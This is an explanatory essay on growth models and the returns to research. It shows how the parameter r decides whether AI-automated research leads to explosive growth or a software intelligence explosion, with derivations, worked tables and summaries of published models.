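# How Sensitive Forecasts of Explosive Growth Are to the Returns to Research

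## How growth models describe the production of ideas

Growth theory is the branch of economics that studies why output per person rises over decades and centuries. In most modern growth models, it rises because research produces new ideas. Economists and AI researchers now use these models to ask what would happen if AI systems took over the research, and their answers range from growth that fades to growth that accelerates until the equations break down. Much of that range comes from one number, the returns to research (r), which is how many times technology doubles for each doubling of research effort once growth has settled to a steady pace.

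In the simplest model of AI improving its own software, software twice as good amounts to twice the research effort. Progress in this model keeps speeding up if r, the returns to research, is above 1, and slows down after an initial burst if r is below 1. Two forecasters could use the same equations and expect AI to take over research in the same year, on the same stock of chips, yet disagree about whether progress will keep speeding up because one puts r at 0.9 and the other at 1.1. Published estimates for AI software fall on both sides of 1.

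### Why ideas differ from other inputs

The economists Paul Romer and Charles Jones built most of the framework behind these forecasts. It starts from the fact that ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of factories can follow the same design at the same time. A lathe or an hour of an engineer's time is rival, because it can serve only one use at once. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer 1990) contrasts a design with the ability to add. Training a second person to add costs as much as training the first, whereas copying a design costs almost nothing compared with creating it.

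Romer's example is a maker of hard disks. The firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time on a 20-megabyte drive, then builds a factory, hires 100 workers and turns out 100,000 drives a year. To double output it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but no second design. Now suppose it had also doubled the engineering time, to 20,000 hours, and come up with a 30-megabyte drive that the same factories could make. With every input doubled, the firm produces three times the storage. In symbols, if output is F(A, X), where A stands for ideas and X for all the rival inputs, then

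F(A, 2X) = 2 × F(A, X), but F(2A, 2X) > 2 × F(A, X).

The second line is what economists mean by increasing returns to scale. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, explained that as a result, output per person depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per person. With capital, the amount per person matters, because a bigger workforce has to share its machines. A larger population can therefore be richer per person simply because it contains more people who might discover something that everyone else can use.

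Increasing returns make accelerating growth possible, but they don't guarantee it. That depends on how hard the next idea is to find.

### The idea production function

Growth models describe the search for ideas with a single equation, the idea production function. In the notation that Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use for a version that Jones introduced in 1995, it reads

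(growth rate of A) = θ × A^(−β) × R^λ.

A is the technology level. For a whole economy, the usual measure is total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. For software, the measure can be efficiency. Erdil and colleagues track the chess program Stockfish, which needed far less computation in 2024 than in 2013 to play at a given strength. R is the research input, the effective effort going into improving A. The constant θ only sets the scale.

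The difficulty exponent, β, governs how fast further percentage gains get harder as A rises. Imagine a team of fixed size that makes a chess program 20% more efficient in a year. Some years later the program is twice as efficient as it was, and the team hasn't changed. What it can now achieve in a year depends on β:

| β | φ = 1 − β | Team's yearly gain after efficiency has doubled |
|---|---|---|
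| 0 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 14% |
| 1 | 0 | 10% |
| 2 | −1 | 5% |

The middle column gives the other common notation. Jones and many others write the equation for the absolute increase in A per unit of time, which is θ × A^φ × R^λ. Dividing by A shows that φ = 1 − β. Some papers use the letters differently. For example, *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses φ for what is β here. At β = 0.5, doubling efficiency lowers the team's percentage gain from 20% to 14%, but 14% of the doubled efficiency is a larger absolute step than 20% of the original. Ideas have therefore become harder to find if measured by percentage gain, but not if measured by absolute gain. Growth economists nearly always mean the percentage.

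The exponent β measures only the net effect of two opposing forces. Past discoveries give researchers knowledge to build on, but they also use up the ideas that are easiest to find. Jones compares this second effect to fishing in a pond where each catch leaves fewer fish.

The parallel-work exponent, λ, describes how the pace of research depends on the number of people working at once. If two programmers find the same speed-up in the same week, the second adds nothing, and this happens more often as more people work on a problem. Jones takes such duplication as a reason to expect λ below 1, and Jones and Williams include it in their model of research spending as "congestion" that researchers impose on one another. If λ = 1, doubling the team doubles the pace, but if λ = 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many people. When λ is below 1, the timing of effort matters as well as the total.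 With λ = 0.5 and A held constant, ten researchers working for ten years would accomplish about three times as much as a hundred working for one.

### A fixed research force, or a growing one

In Romer's 1990 model, the growth rate of A is proportional to the number of researchers (strictly, to their human capital). This is the case β = 0 and λ = 1, so A drops out of the right-hand side. If a thousand researchers raise technology by 2% this year, a thousand researchers will also raise it by 2% a century from now, even though 2% of a much higher level is a much larger absolute gain. Romer justified this by arguing that an engineer today has the same years of schooling as one a hundred years ago but can draw on everything that engineers worked out in between.

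Romer acknowledged that, because his model makes the productivity of research exactly proportional to A, "unbounded growth is more like an assumption than a result of the model." If research productivity rose more slowly than A, people would move from research into manufacturing and growth would slow. Romer thought that choosing between the two cases required evidence, not theory. He chose proportionality partly for convenience and partly because he saw no sign in recent history that research opportunities were diminishing.

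The problem is the assumption that growth is proportional to the number of researchers, which implies that doubling their number permanently doubles the growth rate. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, explained that if a constant share of a growing population works in research, the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

The proportionality in Romer's model between the growth rate and the number of researchers is hard to reconcile with twentieth-century US data. Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, imagined an economist in 1929 who fits a straight line to the logarithm of US output per person since 1880 and extends it to 1987. The forecast is only about 5% too high. Growth averaged 1.81% a year up to 1929 and 1.75% from then on, while the number of scientists and engineers in research and development rose exponentially. The growth figures are noisy, and the 95% confidence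 interval for the change between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987 runs from a fall of 1.69 percentage points to a rise of 1.88. But even a rise of 1.88 points would only slightly more than double the growth rate, and an exponentially growing research workforce soon more than doubles.

A companion paper, *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones 1995), addresses this problem. It keeps research as the source of growth but assumes that percentage gains get harder as technology advances, so β is above zero. Growth then dwindles if the number of researchers is fixed, and keeping it steady takes ever more of them. In the long run, the growth rate depends on how fast the population grows, and research subsidies can raise the level of income but not its long-run growth rate. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth.

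Several economists in the late 1990s rejected this change and kept Romer's exponent. They proposed that a larger population develops a larger variety of products, which spreads researchers out and leaves the number per product unchanged. Growth then stays constant even as the research workforce expands. Jones replied that this works only if variety rises in exact proportion to population. If variety rises more slowly, growth again accelerates without limit, and if it rises faster, long-run growth again depends on population growth. The proposal therefore requires a second exact coincidence in addition to the one Romer's model required.

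Jones calls that sort of coincidence a knife-edge, meaning a single parameter value with different long-run behaviour on either side of it. Suppose the research force stays constant and technology initially grows at 2% a year. If β = 0, growth stays at 2% forever. If β = 0.1, growth falls to 1% after 500 years and keeps falling. If β = −0.1, percentage gains get slightly easier, so growth speeds up and A reaches infinity in year 500. Jones found "little in the way of intuition or evidence to recommend" a β of exactly 0.

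Jones also applied the objection to his own semi-endogenous model. Every model with sustained exponential growth requires some quantity whose increase is exactly proportional to its current size, and in his model that quantity is the population. Jones thought this was the least objectionable place for the assumption, since twice as many people, behaving in the same way, will have about twice as many children. The assumption doesn't mean that the population will keep growing.

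### The growth rate that research can sustain

The steady growth rate follows from the idea production function in two steps. Write g_A for the growth rate of A and g_R for that of research input, and take logarithms of both sides:

log g_A = log θ − β × log A + λ × log R.

In steady growth g_A is constant, so the left side doesn't change over time. The right side can't either, which means that the drag from rising difficulty must exactly cancel the push from rising effort: β × g_A = λ × g_R. Dividing by β gives

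g_A = (λ/β) × g_R = r × g_R.

If research input grows 5% a year and r is 0.3, technology grows 1.5% a year. Research input doubles about every 14 years, and each doubling raises technology by about 23%, so technology takes about 46 years to double. The value of 0.3 is close to the 0.32 that Erdil and Besiroglu take from work by Nicholas Bloom and co-authors on the US economy.

Technology growth returns to 1.5% after a temporary deviation. If it rises above that rate, research difficulty increases faster than effort can offset it, and growth slows again. How long this takes depends on the individual values of λ and β, not on their ratio. An economy with λ = 0.3 and β = 1 has the same r as one with λ = 0.6 and β = 2, but if research input grows at 5%, the first takes about 46 years to close half of a small gap between actual growth and 1.5%, while the second takes about 23. A ratio of growth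 rates observed over a decade or two may therefore differ noticeably from the true r.

Growth of 5% a year can't continue indefinitely with human researchers, because the research workforce can't outgrow the population forever. Jones attributed only about 20% of US growth since the Second World War to the growing population of the countries that produce ideas. He attributed the rest to longer schooling and a rising share of workers in research, both of which must eventually level off.

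AI could remove that ceiling. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) argues that growth sped up for most of history because of a feedback loop: ideas raised output, output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when richer families began to have fewer children. If AI systems can stand in for researchers, output can buy more AI systems, which restores the loop. The growth of research input then depends on how fast technology is growing, so it can no longer be fed into the formula from outside.

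### What "explosive" means

Writers on this subject use the word "explosive" for three different things, and a model can have one of them without the others.

In the sense closest to the mathematics, growth is explosive when its rate keeps rising, however slowly it rises and whatever level it has reached. "Explosive growth" has this meaning wherever the term appears without further qualification. Growth is explosive in Romer's model with a population growing 1% a year, for example, even though a growth rate that starts at 2% would take about 260 years to reach 30%.

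The second usage defines explosive growth by a numerical threshold. Davidson counts growth as explosive when world output rises by more than 30% in a year, roughly ten times the recent pace. Erdil and Besiroglu require world output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so that a rebound from a disaster does not count. An economy whose growth rate jumped to 40% a year and stayed there would meet both definitions, even though its growth rate had stopped rising. Both definitions concern measured world output, which can stay the same even when a chess program doubles in efficiency within a year.

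The third is the finite-time singularity, where A or output reaches infinity at a definite date in the equations, as in the case of β = −0.1 above. Growth in that case passes 30% a year around year 460, four decades before the singularity. A rising growth rate doesn't always lead to a singularity. In Romer's model with a growing population, technology is finite at every date. Davidson describes a curve, fitted by his colleague David Roodman to world output since 10,000 BCE, that reaches infinity by 2047. Because no economy can produce an infinite amount of anything, the curve must stop describing the world by then, but one can't tell from the curve how much earlier that happens.

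## The condition for explosive growth, in software and in the whole economy

In the formula for steady growth, g_A = r × g_R, the growth rate of research input, g_R, is set outside the model. If AI systems instead do all the research, and the amount they do grows as fast as technology improves, then g_R equals g_A and the formula becomes g_A = r × g_A. Unless r is exactly 1, no positive growth rate satisfies this equation, so growth must keep speeding up or keep slowing down.

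### When AI does all the research on AI software

The argument is easiest to follow for AI software. Let A be the software's efficiency, meaning how much AI work a given stock of chips can do. Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), count the AI researchers that a developer can run as efficiency times the computing power set aside for running them, divided by the computing power that one researcher needs at the outset. If the stock of chips doesn't change, research input is simply R = k × A, where k is a constant. Putting this into the idea production function gives

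(growth rate of A) = θ × A^(−β) × (k × A)^λ = θ × k^λ × A^(λ−β).

Whether the growth rate rises or falls as software improves depends on the sign of the exponent λ − β, which equals β × (r − 1). If r is above 1, the exponent is positive and the growth rate rises. If r is 1, A drops out and the growth rate is constant. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls. With β = 1, for example, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 7% if r is 1.1 and lowers it by about 7% if r is 0.9.

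Doubling efficiency doubles the AI research workforce, and the doubled workforce eventually produces r further doublings of efficiency. When r is above 1, each doubling therefore leads to more than one further doubling. The number of chips affects only k, so a developer with ten times as many chips progresses faster at first, but the threshold for r is still 1.

Toby Ord reaches the same threshold in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), but he defines r as 1 + λ − β. Both versions of r cross 1 when λ = β, but they can differ elsewhere. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the returns to research are 2 and Ord's r is 1.5.

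Above the threshold, A reaches infinity at a finite date. Chan and colleagues, who use a version of this model, treat that date as the point where the model breaks down, not as a prediction. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts from their version and replaces smooth progress with separate improvements that arrive at random times. This randomness changes the date of the singularity but not the threshold. In this random version, a singularity is certain if r is above 1 and impossible if r is 1 or less, whatever the typical size of an improvement.

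They also consider a delay between improving the software and putting it to work. If the delay has a fixed length, however short, A stays finite at every date, but growth can still be explosive. With r above 1, the logarithm of A eventually grows by a factor of r in each delay period, so the growth rate keeps climbing. A singularity therefore requires both that r is above 1 and that the time between rounds of improvement shrinks towards zero.

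### What the software result assumes

The derivation assumes full automation, which means that AI systems do every research task and that their contributions add up to a single total. Enough weak researchers can then always replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If people still have to do some essential tasks, more copies of the same AI system eventually stop helping.

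Ord thinks the same simplification errs in the other direction. He points out that if A measures only efficiency, the model describes ever more copies of an equally intelligent system. Real AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and would presumably divide their effort between efficiency and intelligence in whatever way worked best. He therefore regards the model as something like a lower bound. The two views are compatible because Ord is asking what fully automated research could achieve, while Tadepalli is asking what happens before research is fully automated.

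The second premise is that the stock of chips is fixed. Tadepalli defends it by arguing that chips are unlikely to be part of the feedback loop over the short periods in which people worry about a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration driven by better software alone. The premise makes the test stricter, because a growing stock of chips would add research input that the software loop didn't have to generate.

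The model also leaves out every other scarce input, including the computing power that researchers need for experiments. If each researcher needs a fixed amount of computing power, an AI workforce that grows without more chips will soon be unable to test all its ideas.

The threshold for r is 1 only if research input rises in proportion to A. Suppose A measures how cheaply a developer can train a model of a given quality, and each doubling of A lets the developer run only 41% more copies. Research input is then proportional to the square root of A, and r has to exceed 2 before growth accelerates. Li and colleagues show that the threshold also moves if AI systems spend a growing share of their time on something other than research as they improve, because research input then rises more slowly than A.

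An estimate of r is therefore useful only if it uses the same A that determines the size of the AI workforce. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson compare the past growth of software efficiency with that of research effort, which they approximate by the number of human researchers. They find that software efficiency has probably grown faster, which would put r above 1.

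### When output also pays for more machines

Over longer periods the stock of chips isn't fixed, because a richer economy can build more of them. This adds a second feedback loop, in which better technology raises output, part of the extra output pays for more machines, and the machines do more research.

The condition for explosive growth with both loops comes from a 2019 chapter by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. Philip Trammell later found an error in the chapter's proof and supplied a correct one. Charles Jones suspected that a simpler proof existed, and in December 2025 he put the problem to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, which found one. He published the result in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones 2026).

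In this model, machines do a share a of the tasks in production and a share f of the tasks in research. People do the rest, and their number stays constant. Let Y be output, K the stock of machines, L the number of production workers and S the number of human researchers. In the simplest case, output is proportional to A and λ is 1, which gives

Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a)

(growth rate of A) = θ × A^(−β) × K^f × S^(1−f).

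The task shares appear as exponents because the elasticity of substitution between tasks is assumed to be 1. This means that if machines do 10% of the tasks, 10% more machines raise output by about 1%, however many machines there already are. A shortage of human work therefore slows growth but never caps output. A fixed share of output goes into new machines, and a fixed share of existing machines wears out each year.

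The condition comes from following a permanent 1% rise in A once around the loop. Output rises, investment rises with it, and the stock of machines, K, grows until its ratio to output returns to its original level. K has to rise by 1/(1 − a) percent, because the new machines also add to output and so to investment. If machines do half of production (a = 1/2), K ends up 2% higher.

In research, 1% more machines raise research input by f percent. Extra research input raises the growth rate of A only until rising difficulty cancels the gain, which happens when A is f/β percent higher. The original 1% has therefore come back as

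f / (β × (1 − a)) percent.

If the result is more than 1%, each trip round the loop is larger than the one before, and growth explodes. Rearranged, the condition is

f > β × (1 − a).

If f is smaller than the right-hand side, the effect shrinks on each trip around the feedback loop and, because the model holds the human population constant, growth dies away. If the two sides are exactly equal, growth settles at a constant rate.

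To make this precise, the proof rescales machines and technology as x = K^(1−a) and y = A^β, which removes the diminishing returns from each equation. Apart from wear, x then grows at a speed proportional to y^n, with n = 1/β, and y grows at a speed proportional to x^m, with m = f/(1 − a). Eliminating x shows that y eventually grows at least as fast as a constant times y^η, where η = m(n + 1)/(m + 1). So y reaches infinity in finite time if η is above 1, which is true exactly when m × n is above 1. That product equals f/(β(1 − a)), the same number as before. Wear doesn't change the condition, because it grows only in proportion to x and the feedback eventually grows faster.

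### How much automation the exponent demands

If machines do the same share of tasks in production and in research, so that a = f, growth explodes once that share exceeds β/(1 + β). If machines do all the research, growth explodes once their share of production tasks exceeds 1 − 1/β.

| β | Share needed if it is equal in production and research | Share of production needed if machines do all the research |
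|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | none |
| 1 | 50% | any share above zero |
| 3.1 | 76% | 68% |
| 5.4 | 84% | 81% |
| 10 | 91% | 90% |

Bloom and co-authors estimated the value of 3.1 for the US economy. Replacing it with 5.4 would mean that each doubling of A cuts research productivity by a factor of 42 instead of 9, yet the required share would rise by only eight percentage points. As a and f approach 1, the right-hand side of the condition approaches zero. In this model, any finite β therefore leads to an explosion once automation is close enough to complete, and the exponent only affects how much automation is needed.

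These shares include all the work that machines already do, from looms to spreadsheets, so they start above zero. In the version of the model used here, a is also capital's share of income, which is already around a third or more in rich countries.

The table also shows how automating research differs from automating production. With no automation in production (a = 0), growth explodes only if f exceeds β, so even full automation of research is not enough unless β is below 1. This is the same condition as for software, since r = 1/β when λ = 1. Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion in their review of the economic literature on full automation. They find that fully automating production would by itself raise the growth rate dramatically, whereas automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone.

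Erdil and Besiroglu published a version of the economy-wide condition in 2023. They assume that machines can do all the work in production and research, and that output is proportional to A × K^b. Here b is 1 if building a second copy of every factory doubles output, and lower if something that can't expand, such as land, limits production. Their condition is r + b > 1, which is the condition above with f = 1 and b in place of a. Taking r = 0.32, they conclude that b needs to exceed only about 0.68. An estimate of r well below 1 would therefore rule out a software intelligence explosion but still be compatible with explosive growth in the whole economy.

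Erdil and Besiroglu also show that growth of 30% a year doesn't require any research. Their second model holds technology constant, so r plays no part, and lets output be invested in AI workers. At 2023 hardware prices, a machine that matched one worker would cost about $15,000, assuming the human brain performs 10^15 operations per second. The economy would then grow faster than 30% a year if it invested more than about 20% of its output, which many countries already do. This growth is explosive only in the numerical sense, because the model has constant returns to scale and growth settles at a high rate instead of continuing to rise.

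Davidson's 2021 argument rests on the same loop between output and AI workers. Davidson tentatively estimated a 30% chance of growth above 30% a year this century, conditional on sufficiently advanced AI arriving. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by such growth at about even.

### A network of research sectors

Jones's model has a single kind of technology, but chips, AI software and other technologies improve at very different rates for a given research effort, and progress in each speeds up progress in the others. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model the economy as a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes research in others more productive. Better chips and better software both enlarge the AI workforce, and AI workers can do research on chips, software or anything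 else.

Two kinds of feedback run through the network. One is technological and passes directly between research sectors, as when AI workers design chips that run more AI workers. The other is economic. Progress raises output, and the economy spends part of the extra output on more research and more chips. Growth is explosive if the two kinds of feedback together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, restates this condition as whether a dollar spent on running AI models ultimately returns more than a dollar of output.

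Checking the condition requires knowing labour's share of income, how quickly research gets harder in each technology sector, and the share of tasks that AI has taken over in each sector. For how quickly research gets harder, Davidson and colleagues use the estimates by Bloom and co-authors and work on AI software by Anson Ho and co-authors. Ho and co-authors found that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard had fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012.

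With these figures, growth becomes explosive once AI takes over just 13% of tasks in every sector. The effect of automation is far from proportional, since the first 8% doubles the economy's steady growth rate and another five percentage points leave it with no steady rate.

The 13% is far below the 76% in the table, even though both models let tasks combine in the same way. Part of the gap arises because the 13% covers only tasks that people do today, but most of it comes from the two fast-improving technologies. A simplified version of the network, with round numbers, shows how.

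Suppose the AI workforce grows by 1%, and that AI does a share f of what are now human tasks in every sector. Research input rises by f percent everywhere. Chips then improve by f × r_chips percent, software by f × r_software, and general productivity by f × r_general. The larger AI workforce also raises output directly, by f percent once the stock of ordinary machines has caught up. General productivity raises output by more than its own increase, because it too attracts investment in machines, and the multiplier is 1 divided by labour's share of income, s. Since the size of the AI workforce depends on the quality of chips, the quality of software and the amount spent on chips, all of these effects feed back into it. Growth is explosive if

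f × (r_chips + r_software + r_general/s + 1) > 1.

Bloom and co-authors estimate a β of 0.2 for computer chips, so r_chips is 5 if λ is 1. With r_software = 1, r_general = 0.32 and s = 0.6, the bracket is about 7.5, and f has to exceed about 13%. Without the terms for chips and software, the bracket is about 1.5, and f has to exceed 65%.

The close match with the published 13% is partly due to the choice of round numbers, but the calculation shows which returns matter. Halving r_software from 1 to 0.5 raises the required share by only about one percentage point, while halving r_chips raises it to 20%. The low threshold therefore depends heavily on the returns to chip research staying as high as they were during the decades of Moore's law, when the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. Davidson and colleagues likewise find that automating a task in chip research contributes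 several times as much to explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods.

Their best-known result comes from a simulation in which AI does all software research but only 5% of tasks in the rest of the economy. Calibrated to recent trends in AI progress, the simulation reaches a singularity within six years. In the simplified version above, the 5% adds about 0.33 to the strength of the feedback. Software research alone would need an r above 1 to set off an explosion, but with 5% of other tasks automated, about 0.67 is enough. A forecaster who puts r for software at 0.9 would expect a software-only acceleration to fade, but could still expect explosive growth once chips and investment are part of the loop. The condition alone doesn't show how long that takes, and Davidson and colleagues warn that an economy only just past the threshold may need many decades to reach the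 singularity.

They describe the six-year figure as an illustrative, back-of-the-envelope calculation. Both it and the 13% assume that work only people can do never becomes a hard limit. They think such bottlenecks are important in reality, but in their model AI can still cause explosive growth if it takes over new tasks fast enough.

### Why a similar exponent can point the other way

Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, also start from the estimates by Bloom and co-authors, including the β of 3.1, but conclude the opposite, that explosive growth is not imminent and would require "very specific and perhaps unlikely combinations of parameter values".

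The most detailed of their three models has two kinds of technology, AI and everything else, each with its own idea production function. Progress in each makes researchers in the other more productive. The difficulty exponent is 3.1 for general technology and 0.4 for AI, which they take from estimates for the semiconductor industry. The parallel-work exponent is 0.8 for both.

The returns to research are then 0.8/3.1, or about 0.26, for general technology and 0.8/0.4 = 2 for AI. The feedback loop runs through both, so its strength is their product, about 0.52. Because that is below 1, growth settles to a steady rate from any starting point. If the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, general technology eventually improves by 1.6% a year and AI by 5.2%. Before then, AI technology can surge for about a decade until population growth again limits its progress.

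When Almeida and colleagues let the population shrink by 1% a year instead, they report that general knowledge declines by 1.6% a year and AI technology by 5.2%. Their equations don't allow a decline, because the right-hand side of an idea production function is always positive. With ever fewer researchers, progress slows towards zero, but knowledge never shrinks. The negative figures come from applying the formula for steady growth where no steady growth exists. This error doesn't affect the comparison with other models, which is based on the case of a growing population.

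In their calibration, AI research has an r of 2, twice what a software intelligence explosion requires. Growth still stays moderate because better AI directly raises productivity in every field except AI research. It helps AI research only indirectly, by adding to general knowledge, where ideas get harder to find very quickly. The model also has no link from output to chips or other machines, so the number of researchers grows only with the human population, however rich the economy becomes.

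The first omission is enough to explain the result. If AI technology raised the productivity of AI researchers as it does for all other researchers, the growth rate of AI would be proportional to A^(0.8−0.4), where A now stands for AI technology. The exponent is positive, so growth would explode even if general technology did not improve. Almeida and colleagues also try a second set of values, with difficulty exponents of 0.2 for general technology and 0.14 for AI and a parallel-work exponent of 0.1 for both. AI research then has an r of about 0.7 and could not sustain an explosion alone. But if AI raises the productivity of AI researchers, the loop through general technology has a strength of 1.25, and growth explodes again.

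They left these loops out deliberately. They accept that growth would explode if AI could replace human labour entirely, but in January 2024 they regarded such a system as science fiction and chose to study AI as an aid to human researchers. By mid-August 2026, however, OpenAI's research organisation was running its AI agents for 3.1 working days for every working day of its human staff, according to figures that Li and colleagues cite. Li and colleagues caution that such figures measure activity rather than effective research labour, and that people still steer the work. But AI is clearly contributing to AI research, so we can no longer use a model without that link to determine whether an explosion is possible.

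The result depends on the choice of exponent. Almeida and colleagues use 0.4, which describes productivity in the semiconductor industry. Changing only this value, to the 0.2 that Bloom and co-authors give for progress in the chips themselves, would raise the returns to AI research from 2 to 4 and the strength of the loop to 1.03, just over the threshold.

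## What a small change in the exponent does to the path of growth

Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software, software starts out doubling in efficiency every 4.5 months, and β is 1. After 26 months, software is about 50 times as efficient if r is 0.99 and about 60 times as efficient if r is 1.01. An r of 1.01 also leads to a singularity, but only about 54 years from the start. In this model, moving r from just below 1 to just above it determines whether a singularity ever occurs but hardly changes growth over the first two years.

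### Solving the software model

When research input rises in proportion to A, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Write ε for this exponent, so that ε = β(r − 1), and measure A relative to its starting level, so that A begins at 1. If g is the starting growth rate, then

(growth rate of A) = g × A^ε.

The equation has an exact solution because A^(−ε) changes at a constant rate, −εg. It starts at 1, so after time t it equals 1 − εgt. Solving for A gives

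A(t) = (1 − εgt)^(−1/ε).

If ε is positive, the bracket shrinks to zero at t = 1/(εg), the date of the singularity. If ε is negative, the bracket keeps growing, and A eventually rises as a power of time (the fifth power when ε = −0.2). A still grows without limit in this case, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. As ε approaches zero from either side, the formula approaches e^(gt), ordinary exponential growth.

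Time appears only in the product gt, so doubling the starting growth rate makes everything happen twice as fast. The table shows A for β = 1. The times in months are based on the 4.5-month doubling time that Li and colleagues use for illustration, so one unit of gt is about 6.5 months.

| r | gt = 1 (6.5 months) | gt = 2 (13 months) | gt = 4 (26 months) | gt = 10 (65 months) | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
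| 0.8 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 19 | 243 | never |
| 0.95 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 38 | 3,325 | never |
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 55 | 22,026 | never |
| 1.05 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 87 | 1,048,576 | gt = 20 (11 years) |
| 1.2 | 3.1 | 12.9 | 3,125 | past the singularity | gt = 5 (32 months) |

Raising r from 0.95 to 1.05 makes A about 5% higher at gt = 1, 2.3 times as high at gt = 4 and 315 times as high at gt = 10. If r = 1 + ε and ε is small, log A is roughly gt + ε(gt)²/2. The effect of a small change in r on log A therefore grows with the square of the horizon, and is about four times as large for a two-year forecast as for a one-year forecast.

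Over any fixed period, the path of growth changes continuously with r, even at r = 1, where the long-run limit jumps. For any period and any margin of error, all values of r close enough to 1 give paths within that margin of the r = 1 path. The longer the period, the closer r must be to 1. At r = 1.001, for instance, the singularity is about 540 years away, and the path over the first few years is practically the same as at r = 1.

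Exponential growth is therefore a knife-edge only in the long run. Software that has grown at a steady rate for a year or two needn't have an r of exactly 1, since any value close to 1 would produce nearly the same record. (This takes for granted that the growth rate depends on a fixed power of A, which Ord questions in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.)

The gap between 55 and 3,125 in the gt = 4 column looks less dramatic when we compare the time software takes to reach a given level. With r = 1.2, software becomes 55 times as efficient after about 18 months instead of 26. Someone planning for a particular capability would have to be ready eight months earlier, which matters, but far less than a 57-fold difference suggests.

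### The same r with different dates

The returns to research, r, determine which side of the threshold growth is on, but the date of the singularity also depends on β, because ε = β(r − 1). At r = 1.2, the singularity comes at gt = 5 if β is 1, at about 10.5 if β is 0.476, and at 20 if β is 0.25. With the same 4.5-month doubling time, those dates are roughly three, six and eleven years away.

The reason is easiest to see in terms of cumulative research, which is all research effort so far, adjusted for duplication. Tadepalli shows that A^β rises in proportion to this total, and that each 1% increase in the total changes the growth rate by r − 1 percent. At r = 1.2, the growth rate rises by 0.2%, whatever β is. But when β is low, that 1% of research also improves software more, so the same acceleration is spread over more doublings of A and takes longer to arrive.

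Data on past progress are more informative about r than about β. Dividing the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research effort gives an estimate of λ/β, but not of λ or β separately. Evidence could therefore show which side of the threshold r is on and still leave the timing uncertain by a factor of several.

Chan and colleagues worked out one case in full in a 2026 working paper from the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, warns that automated research could compress years of AI progress into months. Li and colleagues report that the working paper's central values are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39 and ε is 0.39. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 0.76 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine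 doublings take about 17 months, whereas at a constant pace they would take more than 40. By then progress is about 11 times as fast as at the start, and the infinitely many doublings that remain would take less than two months in total.

The singularity in this case comes at 19 months. The smooth formula above puts it at 16.65 months, because it lets software speed up during the first doubling as well as after it. The date can therefore shift by more than two months depending on how one interprets "doubling every 4.5 months". Luck can shift it further. If progress comes in discoveries that each double efficiency, Li and colleagues find that the singularity falls between about 10 and 32 months in 90% of cases, even with r known exactly. If each discovery adds only 1%, the range narrows to 15.5 to 18 months.

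Uncertainty about r gives the wait a much longer tail. When r is just above 1, the wait is inversely proportional to r − 1, so lowering r from 1.02 to 1.01 adds 27 years (with β = 1). Li and colleagues illustrate this with a distribution that gives r a 90% chance of lying between 0.727 and 2.094 and a 74% chance of exceeding 1. If r exceeds 1, the median wait is about 17 months, but there is a 15% chance that the wait exceeds five years and a 7% chance that it exceeds ten. The average wait is infinite, because values of r just above 1 imply arbitrarily long waits.

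The interval for r, from 0.727 to 2.094, is also wide enough to matter in the near term. A small error in r changes a one-year forecast only modestly. After 12 months, software is about 5.9 times as efficient if r is 0.95 and 7.0 times if r is 1.05. But it is only 4.5 times as efficient if r is 0.727, and has passed the singularity after six months if r is 2.094.

### A jump at the start and a ceiling at the end

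The formula ignores that the switch to AI researchers could itself abruptly speed up progress, and that software can't improve forever. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, add both to the model. They start from when an AI company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, and hold the company's computing power constant from then on.

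Three main parameters drive their results:

- **The initial speed-up** is how many times faster software progress becomes, compared with 2020–2024, when the AI researchers start work. Three estimates based on surveys of AI researchers gave 10, 21 and 28. A simple model gave 15, of which the extra copies contribute a factor of 2.8 and the faster thinking 5.5. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median, 8, partly because earlier AI systems will already have made some of the easy improvements.
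- **The returns to research, r**, here count only research labour, because the computing power for experiments is fixed. The estimate begins with 1.4, from data on computer vision. Allowing for gains in capability and for improvements made after the main training run raises it to 4. Allowing for fixed computing power, and for returns that worsen before full automation arrives, brings it down to 1.2.
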